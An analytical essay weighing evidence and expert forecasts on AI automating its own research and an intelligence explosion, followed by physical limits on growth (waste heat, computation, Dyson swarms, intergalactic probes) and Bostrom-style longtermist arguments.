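A newer comparison, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, measures cost as well as time. METR ran the test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, with most of those hours spent on ideas that failed.

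METR then had six AI models start from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. For each model, it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement and below which the agent is cheaper. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. At METR's estimated rate, people would gain about 4 percent for $10,000.

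Much of the difference between this result and the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test comes from their starting points. Claude began Anthropic's test with code that left a lot of room for improvement, while people had already found the easier gains in the speedrun through dozens of improvements. The speedrun result fits Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, in which agents quickly exhaust the improvements within their reach. However, METR did not test the strongest models of late 2026, and it measured agents working alone, whereas most of the acceleration at Anthropic comes from people working with AI.

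*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project. In these "shadow evaluations", agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers, whose answers they could not have read, and the original authors judged the results. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy. The outcome still supports what the companies report about their own staff, that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or when a result is good enough. It is also evidence against the view that AI could already take over AI research in mid-2026.

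### More work and more progress

Software developers show the same difference between doing more work and finishing more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. This bears mainly on the third claim, that AI transforms the wider economy. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and these tasks limit output when code becomes easy to produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a similar limit at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint once Claude was producing so much code.

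Some of the extra work is also worth less than the time people would have needed to do it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that sharply reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software. The supervising engineer estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic cites it as an example of work that would not have been done otherwise, so the fixes did not advance the company's research by four years.

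Even if automation speeds up research, the feedback may not sustain itself. If the gains shrink quickly from one generation to the next, as in Chalmers's example of a chain that levels off, the acceleration can die out even as the share of research done by AI approaches 100 percent.

Much of the extra work also comes from companies spending more. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents cost about $2,400 a day in October at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. Researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but eWeek notes that they also had much more compute, so the agents' contribution is hard to isolate. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating progress even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed, but the number of chips at OpenAI did not stay fixed.

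OpenAI's overall rate of progress has risen far less than its use of agents. Agent work per researcher grew elevenfold between May and October 2026. By OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the field since late 2024. Much of the extra agent work is too recent to have affected released models, so a larger effect could still appear in 2027.

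## Surveys, forecasts and the record of past predictions

Company data cover only the last year or two, so people often ask AI researchers what will happen next. News reports usually quote the date by which the researchers expect human-level AI. Researchers who give such a date don't necessarily expect an intelligence explosion, since they may expect human-level AI in 2040 and then decades of gradual improvement.

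### Surveys that ask about an explosion

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed people who publish at the top AI conferences four times since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) went to about 18,500 working email addresses and drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 percent. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so only 299 respondents judged an argument close to Good's.

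The argument supposes that AI systems do nearly all research and development. Improvements in AI then speed up all technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, this feedback "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents gave the probability that the argument is "broadly correct". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the answers from the first survey, in 2016:

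| Probability that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81 to 100 percent | 12 percent of respondents | 9 percent |
| 61 to 80 percent | 17 percent | 20 percent |
| 41 to 60 percent | 21 percent | 24 percent |
| 21 to 40 percent | 24 percent | 24 percent |
| 0 to 20 percent | 26 percent | 23 percent |

In both years, 29 percent of respondents gave the argument a probability above 60 percent, and about half gave it 40 percent or less. Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier between the two surveys, but their views on what would follow hardly changed.

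Respondents who gave low answers may still expect a software intelligence explosion. The question was about a tenfold acceleration of all technology, and someone who expects software to advance quickly while factories and clinical trials slow everything else should reject that. On the other hand, the word "could" makes the argument easier to accept, because a researcher might agree that the feedback could have this effect without expecting it to.

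AI Impacts asked 298 other respondents to assume that human-level AI exists and estimate the chance that technological progress would increase dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answer was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty, the same as in 2016. A third group estimated the chance of machines vastly better than people at every profession, with medians of 10 and 60 percent over the same periods. Müller and Bostrom (2025) also found, in a 2012 and 2013 survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, that experts expected superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI. So the typical respondent seems to expect a large acceleration spread over decades, which is roughly what Chalmers argued for and much slower than the scenarios that now get most attention.

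Researchers at AI companies seem to take rapid acceleration more seriously than academics do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from both groups in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth.

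In another forecasting exercise, from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-range questions) gave a chance of between 8 and 20 percent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, Cunningham and colleagues report. Effective compute combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of software.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 27 of them said that self-improving AI already existed, and slightly fewer said that human-level AI did. The poll counted systems that still needed some human help as self-improving, so the result probably reflects that definition more than the state of AI.

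### Two dates from one survey

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers date from December 2024, before almost all of the evidence from inside AI companies. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing respondents it had invited by mistake.

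Each survey puts the question about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents say when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others say when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the respondents, taken together, gave a 50 percent chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
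|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. A consistent forecast therefore can't put the date for occupations later than the date for tasks. Portfolio says that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the difference is so large. Perhaps "occupation" makes people picture a nurse or a plumber, while "task" makes them picture something short and well defined. The change of wording moves the answer by more than half a century, and a headline that gives only one date hides this difference.

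Low response rates are a limited problem, at least for the traits AI Impacts could check. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted, but their fears about extremely bad outcomes were close to everyone else's. AI Impacts could not make the same check for company staff who do not publish. It thinks the 2024 sample probably under-represents leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. If company researchers are less sceptical, as Field and colleagues found, the surveys understate the share of people building the most advanced systems who expect an intelligence explosion.

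That doesn't show that an explosion is more likely than the surveys suggest, because people who believe in rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem about the whole field, since people may become AI researchers partly because they are optimistic about AI.

### Forecasts of different machines

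The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the 50 percent chance that the date falls by 2050 gives about a 40 percent chance by that year, so their median date without the assumption would be later.

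The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, founded this small group, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which coding agents set off an intelligence explosion in 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

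| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 percent before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
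| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |

The first row is a milestone for AI research alone, so it could arrive long before the others. But differences of definition can't explain all the gaps between the forecasts, and these groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would easily pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test, yet the AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. The institute's panel also gives a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, although its definition leaves out physical work.

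Some of this disagreement arises because the panel answered six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest reason for their new dates. They infer from it that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is slightly less than the speedup one would get by attributing 80 percent of a doubling to AI.

They then extrapolate in several ways. One method extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing which ideas to pursue) and gives a date of July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Another extends the speed-up that company staff report and gives mid-2028. A third keeps only the runs of the group's existing simulation in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and the median date in those runs is February 2027.

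The February date deserves little trust. Even in the most aggressive version of the simulation, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 percent chance. The date therefore comes from the most extreme runs of a model that has just predicted badly, and Lifland and colleagues could not find out what was wrong with it. The update also depends on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times, within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

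Some people who broadly share the group's outlook don't accept its dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome.

### The dates that Good, Vinge and Kurzweil gave

Good thought in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. One failure can't refute a probability only somewhat above one half, but his forecast looked only 35 years ahead and is already off by more than 25.

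In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and about four years remain until 2030. Whether his forecast proves right will depend partly on who judges it, which makes it much harder to check than von Foerster's doomsday prediction. Several heads of AI companies already say the singularity is here, and a generous judge could count that as a success for Vinge, although the end of the human era that he predicted has clearly not happened.

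Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the merger of humans and machines in 2045, and nobody can check either prediction until its date arrives. But researchers' forecasts have moved much closer to the first. In 2016 the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave 2061 as their date for machines that can do every task, 32 years after Kurzweil's. By the end of 2024 their date was 2042, only 13 years after his. This shift counts in Kurzweil's favor only if the researchers were right to move their date earlier, and both of their forecasts may be wrong.

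### Forecasts that were too slow

Good overestimated the speed of progress, but most recent errors have been underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd says that events they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

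To his credit, Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow, but he had publicly argued for short timelines and he chose what to score. The forecasts covered the same 18 months, so their shared error is closer to one surprise than to many separate ones. Predicting six months for something that takes 18 is a threefold error, and an error that size would matter a great deal for a forecast that everything changes next year.

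Researchers' dates for human-level AI have also moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey. A forecaster who expects next year's estimate to be earlier should make this year's estimate earlier, so a good forecaster's revisions should go in both directions. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, but the last two moved the date a total of 18 years earlier in a little over two years, which suggests that the researchers had been slow to account for what AI could already do.

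The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group was already allowing for 2028 when it published the scenario. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier in August, and three months later Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. It is reasonable to change a forecast when evidence arrives, but swings this large show how little the evidence constrained the earlier dates.

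Kokotajlo has a better record than most. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he described the next five years of AI in some detail, and a writer at Astral Codex Ten judged the description largely accurate up to early 2025. American limits on chip exports to China came about 18 months earlier than he predicted, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The assessment isn't independent, because its writer was a volunteer on *AI 2027*.

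Whether events are now ahead of *AI 2027* depends on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Naam finds that between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than the scenario predicted. Both findings can be true if agents help researchers a great deal but cannot replace them.

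### How much weight opinion can bear

People learn to forecast by making many predictions and soon finding out which were wrong, as weather forecasters do every day. Researchers cannot learn to predict an intelligence explosion this way, because nobody has seen one succeed or fail, and a researcher who says in 2024 that something will happen in 2098 will never learn the result. Expertise in training neural networks is also of limited help in answering questions about drug trials, factories or the supply of electricity, all of which affect whether technological progress as a whole speeds up tenfold.

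Experts disagree widely even about a narrow, near-term event. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, so if mathematicians confirm the proof claimed in November 2026, the doubtful quarter will have been badly wrong within about a year of the survey.

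More than half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a probability above 40 percent, so the idea is not a fringe belief. But AI researchers do not agree that an intelligence explosion is coming. Expert opinion is much too weak as evidence to supply a date, or to outweigh good measurements of whether the feedback is accelerating.

Recent warnings about AI provide less evidence than the number of people making them suggests. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the best-known forecasters as a small group, many of whom know one another, and identifies METR's report as the most influential new evidence behind their warnings. Forecasters who change their minds after reading the same report do not each add separate evidence, and most of them could not see the data that Anthropic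 redacted.

Short-range forecasts of measurable quantities deserve more weight, because forecasters can find out whether they were wrong. The AI Futures Project learned something from its failed 4 percent forecast that it could not have learned from a survey about 2098. Its new forecast for 2027 will be harder to score, because no company is likely to face a real choice between its AI systems and its entire research staff. A forecast of how often OpenAI's agents finish four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help would be easier to check.

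## What physics permits

Forecasters will find out within a few years whether AI companies have automated their research. Finding out whether a civilisation can spread across a galaxy will take far longer, but the claim that it can depends on physical laws that scientists have tested much more thoroughly than any model of AI progress.

Physical laws set some limits that engineering can't get around. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and nearly all the energy people use eventually turns into heat. Some feats, such as building an antimatter rocket or a machine that copies itself using asteroid rock, break no known law, but nobody knows how to do them. Such inventions might arrive in fifty years or never, and we can't predict which from physics alone.

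### How long energy use can grow

The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy worked out what would happen if energy use kept growing by 2.3 percent a year. That is slower than the 2.9 percent at which American energy use has grown since 1650, and it multiplies energy use by about ten every century. The number of years needed to get from a power P₀ to a power P is:

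t = ln(P/P₀) / ln(1.023)

About 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach Earth, and energy use would equal that amount in about 400 years if it kept growing exponentially. The Sun's total output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, is about two billion times larger, but energy use would reach it only 950 years later, or about 1,350 years from now. Murphy started from 12 terawatts and got nearly the same dates, because the starting point matters little when growth is exponential.

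On the same curve, energy use would match the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way after about 2,450 years. The speed of light rules this out, since the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across. If a civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light, the volume it occupied would be proportional to the cube of the time elapsed, so after t years its territory would be growing by a fraction 3/t a year. That is 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. No technology could therefore sustain exponential growth in energy use indefinitely.

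Murphy calls his assumptions "deeply flawed" and expects growth to slow as the population levels off. His calculation shows that the growth of the past few centuries can't be permanent, but not when it will stop.

### Waste heat

Earth becomes too hot well before energy use matches the sunlight. A car warms the air and the road, a computer warms the room, and the planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of the balance:

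ΔT/T₀ = (1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature without the extra heat (288 kelvin, or 15°C), ΔT is the warming, Q is the waste heat per square metre, and F is the sunlight that Earth absorbs, about 238 watts per square metre. Q is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, while the greenhouse gases that people have added contribute 2.7.

Some ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of 6°C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. In Balbi and Lingam's equation, that much warming takes about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre, or 500 times today's level. Energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would reach that level in about 270 years, and at 1 percent in about 620. If an explosive economy's energy use grew as fast as its output, at 30 percent a year, it would take 24 years. In Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, Murphy calculates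 that continued growth in energy use would make water boil at Earth's surface in a little over 400 years.

More efficient machines that gave off nine tenths less waste heat would delay this by only a century at 2.3 percent growth. Halving the growth rate would help more, roughly doubling the time it takes to reach the limit, but growth must level off to avoid the limit altogether.

Solar power is a partial exception, since most of the sunlight it uses would have warmed the planet anyway. Solar panels add heat mainly by absorbing light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. That light makes up at most about 30 percent of the power they collect. Even so, covering the whole planet with perfect panels would warm it by about 27°C in this model.

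All these figures concern heat released on Earth, so they limit how much energy people can use there but not how much a civilisation spread through space can use. Factories and data centres in orbit, or on worlds without life, could radiate their heat from a much larger area, though any power they beamed to Earth would still warm it. Balbi and Lingam also mention shading Earth from part of the Sun's light.

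### Growth in value

Karnofsky makes a similar argument about economic output in *This Can't Go On*. If the economy grew 2 percent a year, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in less than 250 years.

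One reply is that value can grow without more matter or energy. A better song needs no more atoms than a worse one, and the number of ways to arrange the atoms of a galaxy is far greater than 10^70. In a follow-up on Cold Takes, Karnofsky answers that after roughly 10,000 years of such growth, every atom in the galaxy would have to correspond to a person whose year was about 20 billion times better than a perfect one.

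Physics doesn't limit the price of a song, so Karnofsky's argument is weaker than the one about heat. Still, it is hard to imagine what growth on that scale would consist of. Because the argument concerns growth over 8,200 years, it leaves room for many more centuries of ordinary growth and gives no reason to expect explosive growth in this century.

In the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*, a commenter who had co-written a paper on the question suggested a firmer limit. If value has to be experienced by minds, and minds are computations, then the physics of computing also limits value.

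### Limits on computation

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The minimum applies to erasing, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy if it ran slowly enough. But the physicists Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that a machine with finite memory eventually has to erase something before it can start new work.

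Present chips use far more energy than this minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 sixteen-bit calculations a second on 700 watts. Each calculation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules, enough to erase more than 200 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If each calculation erases a few thousand bits, the chip uses very roughly 100,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient but still far above the minimum. Computing on Earth could therefore grow enormously without releasing any more heat, which supports the view that value can grow faster than energy use.

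In 2000, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram computer. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of steps a system can take each second is proportional to its energy. If all the computer's mass became usable energy, this "ultimate laptop" could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, more than 10^30 times as many as an H100. Its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control one. Landauer's minimum is a more useful guide to future chips, though neither limit determines how intelligent a computer could be.

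### Taking Mercury apart

A civilisation that needed more energy than Earth can safely handle could collect sunlight in space. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that advanced civilisations might surround their stars with collectors. The most practical version is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate mirrors and solar panels in orbit.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes using Mercury to build a Dyson sphere, a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface and use the power to mine the planet and launch more collectors.

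Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight the collectors receive reaches Mercury as usable energy, and that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material into space. They also assume that half the material becomes collectors, after five years of processing and transport. On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors lifts enough material in five years to make about 670 square kilometres more. Six rounds of this growth are enough to surround the Sun, and in their simulation, dismantling Mercury takes just over 31 years.

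Even if each round of feedback brought only tenfold growth, the swarm would take only about 85 years. But machines would have to do every step, as they would in self-expanding robot factories.

Waste heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. Most of Mercury's mass leaves in the last four years, and for every unit of energy that lifts material, nine go to processing or are lost. If those nine units all became heat at Mercury, its surface would reach about 13,000°C, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. Unless the machines wasted much less energy or did most of the processing elsewhere, keeping the surface below about 700°C would stretch the work to more than 100,000 years, which is still short on a galactic timescale.

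### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg then use the swarm to launch probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and makes whatever else it needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can do any task that can be done. Since an acorn weighing about a gram can build an oak tree, they take 30 grams as a reasonable weight for a replicator. Their upper limit is 500 tons, from a detailed 1980 design.

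Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, would accelerate the probes, so the probes would need fuel only to slow down. The table shows how long a complete swarm would have to run to power all the launches:

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time for 30-gram replicators | Time for 500-ton replicators |
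|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50 percent | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80 percent | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99 percent | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99 percent | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

"Eternity in Six Hours" takes its title from the time the Sun needs to emit enough energy to launch the fusion-powered probes. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, at 9 × 10^20 joules per probe, takes about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. The collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable energy and the launchers waste half of that, so the swarm has to intercept six times as much energy, which the Sun emits in 21,600 seconds. The journeys could take billions of years. Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only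 for very distant galaxies.

A swarm a thousandth of the full size could supply the energy for launches using the fusion design in about 250 days, so the problem with dismantling Mercury quickly only slightly weakens this part of the argument.

### A shrinking reachable universe

Even a probe moving at almost the speed of light could never reach most of the galaxies that telescopes can see, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. In the standard cosmological model, distances between widely separated galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

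If distances between galaxies already doubled every 12 billion years, light leaving Earth today would cover 8.7 billion light years in its first 12 billion years, measured by the distances between galaxies today. In each later period of 12 billion years, it would cover half as much as in the one before, because galaxies would be twice as far apart. The total would never exceed 17.3 billion light years. Using the actual history of expansion, Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit at 16.5 billion.

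Telescopes can in principle detect things that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, but less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe are within reach. Measured in today's distances, the radius of the reachable region shrinks by one light year each year. This removes about one part in 5.5 billion of the region's volume per year, so waiting a thousand years would put less than a millionth of it out of reach.

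The Local Group consists of the 55 or so galaxies that gravity holds together with our own. In about 150 billion years, no signal will be able to pass between it and any other group. Ord warns that all this depends on the standard model of cosmology, which some evidence calls into question. If the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating, the limits could be very different.

### Whether life could last forever

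Dyson argued in 1979 that life could continue forever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a creature copied into a colder form would have the same experiences, only more slowly. At half the temperature, it would live at half the speed and use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. As the universe cooled, life could make its remaining energy last longer and longer.

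Very cold creatures would struggle to get rid of their waste heat, because as a creature gets colder, the heat it can radiate falls faster than the heat it produces. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate and keep radiating heat while it slept. Suppose its temperature while awake and the share of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(-0.4), where t is time. Its total energy use then stays finite, but its total experience grows without limit, in proportion to t^0.2. Each doubling of its experience takes 31 times as long as all the time before it.

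Krauss and Starkman reply that the plan fails in a universe whose expansion is accelerating. Such a universe has a faint background radiation whose temperature never falls to zero, and staying colder than this radiation would use more energy than it saved. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

They also argue that life would end in any expanding universe. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which would eventually fail with nobody awake to repair it. A civilisation can also gather only a finite amount of matter, which has a finite number of possible states, so it would eventually run out of new thoughts. This last argument assumes that consciousness is a kind of computation.

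If the expansion keeps accelerating, Krauss and Starkman seem to be right that life cannot last forever. They allow one speculative exception, that life or information might pass into new universes. The limit hardly matters for visions of a vast future, because Krauss and Starkman estimate that creatures with metabolisms like ours could survive for more than 10^50 years. The universe is now about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

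### Could anyone build the probes?

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their design most vulnerable to dust and low rocket efficiency. A fission rocket needs about a million times the replicator's mass to stop from half the speed of light. If it converted half as much of its fuel into energy, the launch mass would rise about 300-fold, from 31 tons to more than 9,000.

Dust has an even stronger effect, because a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe at 99 percent of the speed of light. The number of probes needed for one to survive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that 31 probes are needed for the farthest galaxies and round this up to 40. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, about 700 trillion probes would be needed.

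These calculations also assume that a probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 15-ton fusion probe that narrow would be about 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. A probe with a more practical shape would hit far more dust, so the design behind the six-hour figure almost certainly needs a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg mention possible shields but don't design one.

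The 30-gram replicator is also very speculative. An acorn grows in soil, air and water that other organisms have helped to prepare, and it builds only an oak tree. The replicator would have to build mines, computer chips and launchers from bare rock, after working for perhaps billions of years without spare parts. A fission probe carrying a 500-ton replicator would weigh about half a billion tons at launch.

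Slower and shorter journeys avoid many of these problems. Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that probes travelling from star to star could cross the Milky Way in 50 million to a billion years. The probes would still need to copy themselves, but they would not have to fly between galaxies at a large fraction of the speed of light. The case for spreading through one galaxy is therefore much stronger than for reaching hundreds of millions of them.

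Armstrong and Sandberg wrote the paper to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common. Probes travelling at half the speed of light and launched two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. One explanation for their absence is that the necessary technology is impossible. Armstrong and Sandberg object that the obstacle would have to stop every species, but a physical limit would do that. The absence of visible aliens is therefore some evidence that self-replicating probes are harder to build than Armstrong and Sandberg assume, although we would also see no aliens if nobody else had ever existed to build the probes.

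## The moral argument for a vast future

The usual moral argument for filling a galaxy is that it could support an enormous number of happy lives, which will never exist if nobody goes there. Bostrom worked out the consequences of this idea in 2003, and most later arguments about the distant future start from his work.

### Astronomical waste

Nearly all the starlight in the universe currently does nobody any good. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counts this as a loss, because an advanced civilisation could use the energy to support people with lives worth living. He estimates the cost of delay for the Virgo Supercluster, a large collection of galaxies that includes our own:

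1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second.
3. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^17 operations a second, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds.
4. All the stars together could run 10^38 minds. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay costs 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second.

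Bostrom also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person. If ten billion biological humans lived around the average star, each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to favour the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years. If civilisation could use the supercluster for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1 percent of the value, about as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of never arriving. People can realistically cause delays of years or decades, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than one in 100 million. The reachable universe is shrinking, but this hardly changes the conclusion because losing 1 percent of it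 takes about 55 million years at the current rate.

Bostrom therefore reduces the utilitarian's task to one rule, "Minimize existential risk!" An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

### The case for strong longtermism

Bostrom's conclusion is easy to dismiss for anyone who isn't a utilitarian or doesn't believe in simulated minds. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, try to reach a similar one from weaker assumptions. They claim that when a society or a philanthropist decides how to spend money, or a graduate chooses a career, the best options are those that are best for the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They need three premises:

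1. The expected number of future lives is vast.
2. Some actions today can predictably improve the far future.
3. The expected benefit of those actions is many times larger than the best that the same money could do in the near term.

For the first premise they use estimates by Toby Newberry of how many people could live in various futures:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
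|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar system | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar system, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

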